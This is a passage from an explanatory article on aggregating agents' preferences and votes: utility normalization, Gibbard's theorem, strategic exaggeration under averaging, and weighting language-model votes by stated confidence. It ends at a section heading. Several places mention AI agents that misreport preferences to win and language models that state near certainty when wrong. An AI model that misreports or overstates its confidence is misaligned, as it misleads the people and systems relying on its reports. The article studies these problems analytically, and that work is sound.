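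An agent can gain by lying under any of these rules. With four options and equal variance, A beats C because X's rescaled gap between them is 2.31 and Y's is 2.00. If Y reports 0.5 for both B and D, instead of its true values of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of its utilities falls to 0.354 and its gap between C and A rises to 2.83. C then wins, and Y gets an option that it really values at 1. Y has to know roughly what X wants, because B might have won if X had liked it too. Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt found equal variance resistant to such lies in some cases where an agent does not know the others' utilities, though Armstrong did not fully follow the argument.

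Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if three or more options can win and agents may have any preferences, every strategy-proof rule that always names a single winner is a dictatorship. Gibbard's proof covers numerical reports as well as rankings. It does not rule out schemes in which agents pay money, because their designers can assume that every agent prefers to pay less.

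*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the same limits apply when developers train a reward model on comparisons from several human annotators. Every method of combining the comparisons violates one of the classical conditions, and developers usually don't state which. If they take a majority vote on each comparison, an annotator who knows this can misreport to change the outcome.

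### The unit behind each rule

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask what could justify treating several agents' utilities as if they had a common unit. Their answer is a change that every agent likes and that comes in measurable amounts, which they call a virtual commodity. Money is the familiar case. If an extra dollar always adds exactly 1 to each agent's utility, a gap of 5 is worth five dollars to every one of them. In general, let φ_t(x) be the outcome x plus t units of the commodity. The agents' utilities are comparable if

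u_i(φ_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t

for every agent i, every outcome x and every feasible amount t.

They prove that every well-behaved utility function has a unit of this kind, and that choosing the unit fixes the function except for an added constant. They also prove that a group has to add up the utilities if it uses only comparisons in the common unit, treats all agents alike and otherwise meets Arrow's conditions. Their result does not determine which unit to choose.

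When the outcomes are gambles over money prizes, a commodity can be a shift in the probabilities. One such shift moves probability from the smallest prize to the largest. All agents agree that these are the worst and best prizes, so a full shift is worth each agent's whole range of utility, and measuring utility in this unit gives relative utilitarianism. Shifts between other prizes give other weights, which Harsanyi's theorem left open. A third kind of shift multiplies the probabilities of all prizes except the smallest by the same factor. The comparable utilities are then the logarithms of the agents' gains over the worst prize, and adding them amounts to multiplying the gains, which is the Nash social welfare function. Caradonna and Raines conclude that these well-known methods differ only in their implicit unit.

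X and Y disagree about which option is best, but the definition still allows them several common units. One is the gain from moving probability from B to an even mix of A and C. This gives each agent 0.5 per unit of probability moved, so their utilities count equally and A ties with C. Another is the gain from moving probability from E to the same mix, which gives X 0.5 and Y 1.5. Y's utilities then count a third as much as X's, and A wins.

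If two agents have exactly opposite preferences, no change pleases both, so they have no common unit for measuring gains and losses. Money can be a poor unit even when every agent values it. A reader of Armstrong's first post suggested setting the value of one dollar equal for every theory, and the discussion soon turned to theories that place little value on dollars. If a dollar adds only 0.001 to an agent's utility, scaling that to 1 multiplies the utility of everything else the agent cares about by 1,000.

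Designers still have to choose a unit. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) combines stakeholders' preferences about how to allocate donor hearts. Each stakeholder has a list of weights on different criteria. The method scales each list so that the squares of its weights add up to 1, then averages the lists. The paper notes that one could instead scale the weights to add up to 1. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about the first of two criteria and another cares equally about both. The first criterion then gets 2.4 times the weight of the second if the squares add up to 1, and 3 times if the weights do.

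### Ranking whole policies by volume

A designer can also ignore how much each agent prefers one option to another and keep only the order of its preferences. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) does this for a system that must follow one policy on behalf of several agents with different reward functions. A policy gives the probability that the system takes each action in each state.

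There are too many policies to list and rank, so Alamdari and colleagues measure volumes. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates show how often it takes each action in each state. Together, the points form a solid shape with flat sides. An agent's score for a policy is the share of the shape's volume occupied by policies the agent likes less. With one state and two actions, the shape is a line from 0 to 1. A policy that takes action 1 with probability 0.7 scores 70 percent for an agent that wants action 1 and 30 percent for an agent that wants action 2. Multiplying an agent's rewards by ten does not change its scores.

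Several voting rules can use these scores. One adds them up, like a Borda count, which gives an option a point for every option ranked below it. Another, max-quantile, makes the lowest score as high as possible. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that scores at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, with every agent. The policy at the shape's centre of mass achieves this, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

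The rules were tested on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at each step. In one version, each of five agents cared about a different warehouse, and the sizes of the rewards varied at random. The table shows the Gini index, which is 0 when all agents do equally well, and the Nash welfare, where higher is better.

| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.439 | 0.050 |
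| Best result for the worst-off agent | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 |

The first two rules did badly because they used the random reward sizes without adjusting them. Alamdari and colleagues measured each agent's result on a scale from its worst possible return to its best, which is the equal-range method again, but they did not test a rule that adds up rewards rescaled this way. The experiment therefore shows that raw totals are unsafe, but not that volumes do better than a simple normalization.

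Volumes also depend on the list of actions. Suppose X and Y may choose a policy that mixes A, B and C. The Borda count then gives A and C a probability of one half each. If we add D, the copy of C, A's probability drops to one third. The extra action adds many policies that differ only in how they divide probability between C and D, which changes the volumes that both agents' scores depend on.

Computing the volumes also takes work. The program sampled 500,000 random policies for each test, and Alamdari and colleagues say that handling more than thousands of agents, states or actions will need better algorithms. They also expect that agents could gain by misreporting their rewards, but say this would be harder if the system learned each agent's rewards by watching it act, since the agent would have to change its behaviour to mislead the system.

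### Rankings with marks for strong preferences

In *Voting with Preference Intensities*, Kahng, Latifian and Shah (2023) use a little more information than a ranking. Each agent ranks the options and can put a mark between two adjacent ones to show that it likes the upper one much better. The designer picks a number α between 0 and 1, and a mark means that the lower option is worth at most α times as much as the upper one. If α is 0.5, the lower option is worth at most half as much.

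Many sets of utilities fit the same marked ranking, so Kahng and colleagues judge an outcome by its distortion. They divide the highest total utility any option could have provided by the total utility of the chosen option, and distortion is the largest value this ratio takes across all sets of utilities that fit the reports. A distortion of 1 means the chosen option is certainly the best.

Suppose agent 1 prefers A to B, agent 2 prefers B to A, and each agent's utilities add up to 1. If the group chooses A, the worst case is that agent 1 hardly cares, valuing each option at 0.5, while agent 2 values B at 1 and A at 0. The total utility is then 1.5 for B and 0.5 for A, so the distortion is 1.5/0.5 = 3. If agent 1 marks its preference, with α = 0.5, it must value A at ⅔ or more. In the worst case, the total is now 4/3 for B and ⅔ for A, so the distortion falls to 2. Choosing B would still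 have a distortion of at least 3, so the group has a reason to choose A.

With m options and no marks, the best possible guarantee grows in proportion to m² for deterministic rules and √m for randomized ones. Voluntary marks cannot improve these guarantees, because in the worst case nobody uses them. But when agents do make marks, a rule that ignores them can do much worse than one that uses them. For a fixed α below 1, the loss can reach a factor proportional to √m for randomized rules and at least m for deterministic ones.

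The designer can also require a mark wherever the gap is large enough, so that a missing mark is informative too. This does not improve the worst case beyond √m for randomized rules. Kahng and colleagues leave open how much it could help deterministic rules.

*Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies the same ballots but assumes that agents and options are points in a space, and that how bad an option is for an agent equals the distance between them. The best distortion that rankings alone can guarantee is then 3. Requiring marks lowers it below 3, and well below if every agent's first mark comes near the top of its ranking. It stays at 3 if marks are voluntary.

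These guarantees still assume a common unit. Kahng and colleagues require each agent's utilities to add up to 1. This is another normalization, but they use it to judge the outcome, and agents never have to report these numbers. Abbaszadeh and colleagues measure all agents' costs as distances in the same space. Both papers also assume the marks are honest, so the true distortion can exceed the guarantee if an agent adds a false mark to win.

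## Averaging moral preferences and the gain from exaggeration

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed that self-driving cars settle moral dilemmas by vote. A car whose brakes have failed may have to choose between hitting a wall, which kills its passengers, and swerving into people on a crossing. Ethicists do not agree on what it should do, so the car would follow the combined preferences of 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website where people chose between pairs of such outcomes. A program learns a model of each visitor, and the models are the agents that vote.

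### How the averaging works

The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers. They include how many people of various kinds are involved, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. A visitor's model is a preference vector β, a list of 23 weights, one for each number. The model scores an outcome x by multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, written β·x.

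The program picks the weights β that make the visitor's answers most probable. It assumes that the visitor prefers outcome X to outcome Z with probability Φ(β·(X − Z)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two outcomes have equal scores, the visitor is equally likely to choose either, and if the scores are far apart, the visitor almost certainly chooses the higher one. The system then averages all the visitors' weight vectors, and the car takes the outcome with the highest score under the average.

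Averaging in advance saves time, because a car can't consult a million models in the last second before a crash. Noothigattu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 3,000 dilemmas by comparing the average's choice with the winner of a Borda count over the separate models. The two agreed 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. The individual models are probably less accurate, because Moral Machine visitors made only about 14 comparisons each. In a simulation with known preferences, 30 comparisons per voter identified the right winner 84.3 percent of the time.

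The method also measures the strength of each visitor's preferences relative to the random noise in their choices, and it assumes that this noise is the same for everyone. A visitor who answers very consistently therefore gets larger weights than one who wavers, and so counts for more in the average. Consistency may reflect strong feelings, but it may also come from following a simple rule without much thought.

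### A majority and a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how this kind of averaging treats a minority. Their model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. The minority's share of the population is α, which is less than one half. Each group reports a preference vector directly, and the system computes

(1 − α) × (the majority's vector) + α × (the minority's vector).

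Every reported vector must have length 1, which is another normalization. A group therefore gains nothing by multiplying all its weights by ten. It can exaggerate only by changing the proportions between its weights, which changes the vector's direction.

If the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction, two vectors disagree about a share of all pairs equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. Vectors 60° apart disagree about one pair in three. Among these disputed pairs, the minority gets its way in a share equal to

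(angle between the average and the majority) ÷ (angle between the minority and the majority).

For a minority of 30 percent that reports honestly, as the majority does, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

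The minority always wins less than its 30 percent share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. Opposed weights cancel out, and most of what remains reflects the majority's preferences. Still, honest averaging protects the minority somewhat, since a majority vote on each pair would give it nothing.

### What each group gains by overstating

Suppose only two features matter: how many people survive, and whether the car spares people crossing legally. A majority of 70 percent cares only about survivors, so its true weights are (1, 0). The minority cares about both features but more about legality, with true weights of (0.50, 0.87). The two vectors are 60° apart.

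| | Majority reports | Minority reports | Average | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | (1, 0) | (0.50, 0.87) | (0.85, 0.26) | 28% |
| Only the minority exaggerates | (1, 0) | (−0.43, 0.90) | (0.57, 0.27) | 42% |
| Both exaggerate | (0.90, −0.43) | (0, 1) | (0.63, 0) | 0% |

If the majority is honest, the minority does best to report a negative weight on survivors, as if it wanted more people to die. This offsets part of the majority's weight on survivors, so legality counts for relatively more in the average. The majority can respond by reporting a weight of −0.43 on legality, as if it wanted law-abiding pedestrians to be hit. Multiplied by the majority's 70 percent share, this cancels the minority's weight of 1 multiplied by its 30 percent share, and the car then ignores legality altogether.

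The last row is an equilibrium, meaning that neither group can do better by changing only its own report. Going back to the truth would not help the minority. The average would then be (0.78, −0.04), and in 1.6 percent of all cases the car would do something that both groups oppose.

Feffer and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that brings the average back to its own true direction, because it has more weight. In every equilibrium, therefore, the majority wins all the disputes. The most that a minority can turn the average away from the majority's report is arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is 25.4° for a minority of 30 percent. An equilibrium exists exactly when the angle between the groups' true vectors is smaller than

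180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)).

The limit is 154.6° for a minority of 30 percent and 125.1° for a minority of 45 percent. At larger angles, the groups are nearly opposite. When the majority leans away from the minority, the minority does better by pulling the average around from the other side. The majority then has to lean the other way, and the reports never settle. These results apply only to groups that do not randomize their reports.

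Strategic reporting thus turns averaging into majority rule and removes the protection that honest averaging gave the minority. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group need not coordinate for this to happen, as long as they know the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. This is more plausible for ten software agents than for 1.3 million people, each of whom barely moves the average. Moral Machine visitors also had little reason to exaggerate, since the site's original purpose was to study how people make such judgements. Their answers might differ if they knew real cars would act on them.

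Using the median of each weight instead of the average would remove the gain from lying in this model. But the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority would lose every dispute even when everyone was honest.

### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard's theorem, which also limits the normalization rules, shows that other ways of combining reports have the same weakness. The theorem, proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973), applies to every procedure in which the agents' reports, of whatever kind, determine one of at least three possible outcomes without chance. If every agent, whatever its preferences, has a report that serves it best no matter what the others do, then one agent is a dictator, able to bring about any possible outcome alone.

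The better-known Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the special case in which the reports are rankings, and the general case follows from it. If each agent always had a best report, a program could collect the agents' rankings and submit the best reports for them. Together, the program and the original procedure would be a strategy-proof rule based on rankings, so by the theorem one agent would have to be a dictator.

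The proof for rankings relies on Arrow's theorem. To compare two options, we have every agent move both to the top of its ranking, in the order it really prefers, and put the other options below in a fixed order, then see which of the two wins. If the rule is strategy-proof, these comparisons form a group ranking that meets Arrow's other conditions, and the theorem implies that such a ranking has a dictator.

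Score voting shows what goes wrong when there is no dictator. Suppose an agent values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0, and can give each option from 0 to 10 points. It gives A 10 points and C none, but what should it give B?

| Other agents' totals for A, B, C | Winner if B gets 6 | Winner if B gets 0 | Winner if B gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 18, 10 | B | A | B |
| 5, 12, 20 | C | C | B |

In the first case, B is the only obstacle to A, so the agent should give B 0 points. In the second, B is the only option that can stop C, so the agent should give B 10 points. The honest score of 6 fails in both cases. The agent can't choose the right score without knowing or guessing what the others will do.

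With only two options, majority rule is strategy-proof, because voting for the option an agent likes less can never help that agent. But majority rule ignores how strongly agents feel, and so must any strategy-proof rule for two options that doesn't use payments or chance. If reporting a strong preference could ever change the result in an agent's favour, an agent with a weak preference for the same option would have the same reason to report a strong one.

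### Scores in large and small groups

Gibbard's theorem does not say how much agents will exaggerate. Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, answer this for large electorates. A voter's scores matter only if they break a tie for first place, and in a large electorate a single ballot hardly affects how likely each tie is. Let p(AB) be the probability of a tie between A and B, and p(BC) the probability of one between B and C. For the agent in the example, each extra point for B has an expected value proportional to

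6 × p(BC) − 4 × p(AB).

The first term is the gain from B beating C, and the second is the loss from B beating A. The value of a point doesn't depend on how many points B already has, so if the first point is worth giving, so is the tenth. The agent should give B 10 points if p(BC) is more than two thirds of p(AB), and none if it is less. If the two terms are equal, the agent has no reason to prefer an extreme score.

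If all voters reason this way, score voting becomes equivalent to approval voting, in which each voter approves or rejects each option. The two systems have the same equilibria and likely winners, however fine the scoring scale is. Núñez and Laslier find a similar result for cumulative voting, in which voters divide a fixed number of points among the options in a single election. Strategic voters put all their points on one option, so the system becomes equivalent to ordinary voting for one option.

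These results do not hold for small electorates, and most committees of AI agents have only a few members. In an example from Núñez and Laslier, seven voters can each give 0, 1 or 2 points to each of three options. Two of the voters value options 1, 2 and 3 at 0, 6 and 1, and in the equilibrium both give these options 0, 2 and 1 points. Another voter chooses at random how many points to give option 2, so it gets a total of 4, 5 or 6 points with equal probability, while options 1 and 3 get 6 points each.

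If a lottery breaks ties, each of these two voters has an expected utility of 1.11. Giving option 3 no points would reduce this to 1.00, because option 1 would win outright two times in three. Giving option 3 two points would make it win outright, which is also worth 1.00. The middle score is therefore the best choice, but it isn't honest, because if option 2's utility of 6 corresponds to 2 points, option 3's utility of 1 corresponds to a third of a point.

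So voters in a small group don't always give extreme scores, but that doesn't mean their scores are accurate. In an earlier working paper, *Overstating* (2010), the same two economists found that voters in small electorates need not overstate, but that offering them more grades does not significantly change which options can win. If agents vote strategically, replacing a scale of 0 to 2 with one of 0 to 100 may achieve very little. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) compared eight voting rules in computer simulations. Score voting and approval voting were among the four most vulnerable to strategic voting, and the Hare rule, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, was the least vulnerable.

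### What a cap on scores achieves

A cap on scores limits the damage one exaggerating agent can do. Without it, an agent can report a score of a million and outvote everyone else, and the others can respond only by reporting even larger ones. With scores from 0 to 10, no agent can shift the gap between two options by more than 10 points in either direction.

But the cap does not make agents report honestly. In the opening three-agent example, agent 1 reported 10 for A, agents 2 and 3 each reported 4 for B, and A won by 10 to 8. With scores capped at 10, if agent 2 raises its score to 10 and agent 3 stays honest, B wins by 14 to 10. Agent 2 then has two and a half times the influence of agent 3, although both first reported 4. If agent 3 also reports 10, B wins by 20 to 10, which is the same as a two-to-one majority vote.

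Relying on a cap therefore gives the most influence to the agents most willing to exaggerate. This is a particular problem in groups where some agents may have learned to report accurately and others to win. The cap also doesn't give the agents a common unit, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer noted of their own limits on reports.

### Payments, budgets and chance

Payments avoid Gibbard's theorem because a designer can assume that every agent prefers to pay less. The Clarke tax relies on this assumption, and it makes exaggeration pointless by charging an agent for the loss its report causes the others.

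A limited budget of points over many decisions also discourages exaggeration, because points spent on one decision are not available for the next. In quadratic voting, each additional vote on a decision takes more points than the last. The theorem still limits what budgets can achieve, because we can treat a whole series of decisions as one large decision with many possible outcomes. An agent may still gain by saving points on an issue that it expects to win anyway, but it can no longer claim to care as much as possible about everything.

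A random dictatorship gives agents no reason to lie, and it needs no payments. The system picks one agent at random and follows its preferences, so each agent's report matters only when that agent decides alone. Feffer and colleagues point out that a minority of 30 percent would win 30 percent of disputes on average, which is more than honest averaging gives it. They also note the objections that this method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the agent picked. These objections are weaker for small decisions that come up many times a day than for a single important one, because the results of repeated decisions even out.

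*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that there are few alternatives if agents report rankings. Every strategy-proof scheme is a lottery over simpler schemes in which either only one agent can affect the result or only two fixed options can win. If the scheme must also never choose an option when another is better for everyone, it must be a lottery over dictators.

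Such a lottery can miss a good compromise. Suppose one agent values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 9 and 10. A random dictatorship picks A or C with equal probability, so each agent's expected utility is 5, while B would give each of them 9. Gibbard also proved that a strategy-proof scheme can rule out all such losses only if it makes one agent a permanent dictator.

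## Language models that weight votes by stated confidence

When several language models answer the same factual question, a natural way to weight their votes is by how confident each model says it is. Unlike strength of preference, confidence can be checked against the facts, so different models' reports can be compared on a common scale. But models often report near certainty when they are wrong, so weighting votes by stated confidence may do no better than a simple majority vote.

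### ReConcile

In *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023), three models discuss a question and then vote. The models were ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, all long since superseded. Each model first gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then reads what the other two wrote, including their confidence, and may revise its answer. The discussion ends when all three agree, or after three rounds. The system converts each confidence into a weight, adds up the weights behind each answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

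| Stated confidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 and under 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

The steps are used because language models report high confidence for almost everything, so the raw numbers differ little. Suppose one of three models answers yes with confidence 0.95 and the other two answer no with 0.7 each. No wins by 1.4 to 0.95 when votes are weighted by raw confidence, but yes wins by 0.8 to 0.6 when the steps are applied.

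On a yes-or-no question with three voters, weighting votes by raw confidence can rarely overturn a majority. The lone model would need to report a higher confidence than the other two combined, and it can't report more than 1. At least one of the other two would therefore have to report less than 0.5, meaning that its answer is probably wrong by its own estimate.

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of voting on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

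| Weight of each vote | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 76% | 83% |
| Raw confidence | 78% | 84% |
| Recalibrated confidence | 79% | 85% |

The order is what one would hope for, but the evidence is weak. Each test used 100 questions, so one percentage point is a single question, and the researchers chose their steps using this same comparison. Four other sets of steps scored between 77 and 79 percent on StrategyQA and between 82 and 84 percent on GSM8K. The gain from raw confidence on StrategyQA may just be variation between runs, since raw confidence should rarely change the result there.

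Using different models mattered more than using confidence. In another test on StrategyQA, the full system scored 79.0 percent. Without confidence it scored 77.7 percent, and with three copies of ChatGPT it scored 72.2 percent.

### The best weight for independent voters

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely before anyone votes, and we know each agent's probability p of being right. An agent with p = 0.9 votes for A nine times as often when A is right as when B is right. Its vote therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine. In general, a vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p/(1 − p). If the agents make their errors independently, we can multiply these factors together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The group is most likely to be right if each vote has the weight

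ln(p/(1 − p)),

known as the log-odds, and the answer with the larger total wins.

Now let one agent at 0.9 vote for A and three agents at 0.6 vote for B.

| Weight of each vote | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 1 | 3 | B |
| Raw confidence | 0.9 | 1.8 | B |
| ReConcile's steps | 0.8 | 0.3 | A |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | 1.22 | A |

A is the better choice. The vote for A multiplies its odds by 9, while the three votes for B multiply B's odds by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 3.375. That leaves A with a 73 percent chance of being right. It would take six agents at 0.6 to outvote the one at 0.9.

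Weighting votes by raw confidence is flawed because, on a two-way question, an agent with p = 0.5 is only guessing but still gets half a vote. Its log-odds weight is zero. Below 0.5, the log-odds weight is negative, so a vote for A counts in favour of B.

ReConcile's stepped weights happen to be close to the log-odds. If we scale the log-odds so that a confidence of 0.95 has a weight of 0.8, as it does in ReConcile, then confidences of 0.85, 0.7 and 0.6 have weights of 0.47, 0.23 and 0.11. ReConcile gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The two differ most at the top of the scale, where the log-odds grow without limit. Without that scaling, a confidence of 0.99 has a weight of 4.60, 0.999 has a weight of 6.91, and an agent that reports 1.0 outvotes any number of others. Log-odds weights therefore need a cap or a correction for overconfidence before anyone can safely apply them to the confidences that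 language models report. Other curves are possible, and one recent ensemble uses square-root votes.

### Questions with more than two answers

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the formula to questions with K possible answers. Their system shuffles the labels of the answers at random, so a model's wrong vote is equally likely to fall on any of the K − 1 wrong labels. If a model is right with probability x, it votes for an answer with probability x when that answer is right, and with probability (1 − x)/(K − 1) when some other answer is. Dividing the one by the other and taking the logarithm gives the weight

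ln((K − 1)x/(1 − x)).

They call this rule Optimal Weight and prove that, if the models' errors are independent, no other way of combining the votes is right more often. When there are only two possible answers, the weights are the log-odds.

Having more possible answers can change which one wins. On a question with four answers, an agent at 0.9 has a weight of 3.30 and an agent at 0.6 has a weight of 1.50. The three agents at 0.6 now have a total weight of 4.51 and outvote the one at 0.9. Their agreement is much better evidence than it would be on a yes-or-no question, where three wrong agents always give the same answer. On a four-way question, three agents who are independently wrong all pick the same wrong answer only one time in nine.

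In this rule, x is a model's average accuracy over many questions, not the confidence it states about a single question. Ai and colleagues estimate x without an answer key, from how often the models agree. If one model is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and another on 60 percent, they should agree on 58 percent of them. With several models, a program can search for the accuracies that best fit all the agreement rates.

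They tested the rule on three tasks: predicting which of two chatbot responses a dataset marks as better (UltraFeedback), answering four-way exam questions (MMLU), and predicting which mothers will drop out of a telephone health programme (ARMMAN). These are the results for a group of four fairly strong models:

| Task | One vote each | Optimal Weight | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
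| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The version that estimates accuracy from agreement did better than majority voting in 47 of 48 cases, across 16 groups of models and three tasks, though the gains were small. This is good evidence for weighting models by their general reliability. Stated confidence could in principle do better still, because it may be lower on the questions a model is more likely to get wrong.

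### When agents share their errors

Adding log-odds weights assumes that each vote is new evidence, but language models learn from much of the same text and often give the same wrong answer. Suppose three copies of one model each vote for B with confidence 0.7, and a different model votes for A with confidence 0.9. B wins, with a total weight of 2.54 to A's 2.20. But if the copies always make the same mistakes, they amount to a single vote with a weight of 0.85, and A should win.

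The tests by Ai and colleagues show signs of this problem. On the MMLU questions where at least two of the four models had picked the same wrong answer, Optimal Weight was right 24.8 percent of the time and majority voting 17.2 percent. When they added four weaker models from the same families, Optimal Weight's accuracy fell on all three tasks, including from 73.7 to 72.4 percent on UltraFeedback. If the errors were independent and the weights correct, an extra voter could not make the group less accurate on average, because the rule would give a useless voter no weight. So either the models shared errors or the estimates of their accuracy were wrong.

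Discussion makes agents even less independent. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, studied how confident a pair of models should be after a debate. If two independent agents at 0.8 agree, the probability that they are right is

(0.8 × 0.8)/(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94.

If one of them copied the other, the combined probability is still 0.8. Elahi and colleagues found that adding the log-odds made the pair overconfident. They correct this by multiplying the total by a discount w between 0 and 1, which they choose using questions with known answers. In this example, w = 1 gives a probability of 0.94 and w = 0.5 gives 0.8.

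With two agents, the discount changes the pair's confidence but not its answer. In a larger group, the discount has to depend on which agents resemble each other. A single discount for everyone would shrink both totals in the example of the three copies by the same proportion, and B would still win.

### How informative stated confidence is

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found in *The Cost of Consensus* that stated confidence can be almost worthless. They had teams of ten copies of the same small model (7 to 8 billion parameters) debate hard arithmetic problems (GSM-Hard) and university-level exam questions (MMLU-Hard) for three rounds. On the arithmetic problems, copies of Ministral-3-8B ended the debate with an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100, but only 14.4 percent of their individual answers were right.

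A weighted vote can still work when agents are overconfident. If every agent added 30 points to its confidence, those with right answers could still have the highest numbers. The gap in average confidence between right and wrong agents matters more. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured this gap after a debate and, for comparison, after agents had revised their answers the same number of times without seeing each other's.

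| Model and test | Gap after revising alone | Gap after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Debate narrowed the gap in all six cases. A likely reason is that agents often switched to the most common answer and became confident in it whether or not it was right.

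The reports also varied too little to be of much use. Before any debate, between 79 and 96 percent of them, depending on the model, were exactly 100. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, all ten agents reported the same number, so weighting their votes by confidence would have given the same result as counting them. The teams in this study counted votes and used confidence only to break ties, so the study is evidence about the reports but doesn't directly test weighted voting.

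Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested weighted voting in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* and found that it helped. They had gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, answer each question in eight classification tasks 16 times, then combined the answers in three ways.

| Weight of each answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One vote each | 73.1% |
| 3, 2 or 1, for "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain" | 75.3% |
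| A score from 0 to 10 | 78.3% |

A gain of five percentage points is large for a change in how votes are counted. The prompt for the plain vote did not ask for confidence, but this difference in wording seems unlikely to explain much of the gain, because removing the request for confidence left accuracy unchanged in a separate test on other models. All the votes came from one model, which is a bigger limitation because the experiment did not test what happens when two models use the same scale differently. Zhang and colleagues present the experiment only as an illustration.

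The two studies are compatible. A weighted vote works if right answers tend to have higher scores than wrong answers to the same question, even if none of the scores is an accurate probability. The scores from gpt-4.1-nano were spread over many values, whereas most of the scores in the debating teams were 100. Prompt wording can also distort the scores. In tests on other models, Zhang and colleagues found that adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to a prompt raised stated confidence but made it a poorer guide to the probability the model internally assigned to its answer.

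Stated confidence may be less informative on long tasks than on single questions. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the current step number.

### Calibration by rescaling

If a model is predictably overconfident, a designer can correct its reports. Lin and Hooi (2025) compared several such corrections in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*. They had GPT-4o-mini debate either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4, and if the two still disagreed after the debate, the more confident model's answer won. They measured confidence either by asking the model for a number or by computing the probability it assigned to the words of its answer.

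One of their methods, Platt scaling, replaces a raw score s with

1/(1 + e^−(As + B)),

where A and B are the numbers that best fit a set of questions with known answers. With A = 4 and B = −2.95, for example, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.70 and a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.37. Histogram binning instead sorts the scores into ranges and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its range.

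Correcting each model's stated confidence separately puts all the models on a common scale. Normalization rules for utilities also do this, but their scale is a convention, whereas a model's confidence can be checked against how often its answers are correct.

The largest gain came on BIGGSM, a set of long arithmetic problems, where Platt scaling raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 from 69.4 to 74.7 percent with confidence computed from word probabilities. On MMLU, the same pair's accuracy was 80.5 percent without confidence scores, 80.1 percent with raw scores and 83.5 percent with Platt scaling. Lin and Hooi also looked at the MMLU questions that only one model answered correctly. With raw scores, the correct model was the more confident one in 61 percent of these cases before the debate, but in only 27 percent after one round. With Platt scaling, the figures were 67 and 58 percent.

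Calibration did not always help. Across four benchmarks, two pairs of models and two measures of confidence, Platt scaling did better than raw confidence in 12 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. Histogram binning did worse than raw confidence in 11 of 16. Calibration also needs questions with known answers, and a correction fitted to one kind of question may not work for another.

Rescaling cannot separate identical reports. If a model always reports a confidence of 100 and is right 60 percent of the time, calibration turns every report into 0.6. That number reflects the model's general reliability, which Optimal Weight already uses, and adds no information about the particular question.

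### Calibration by training

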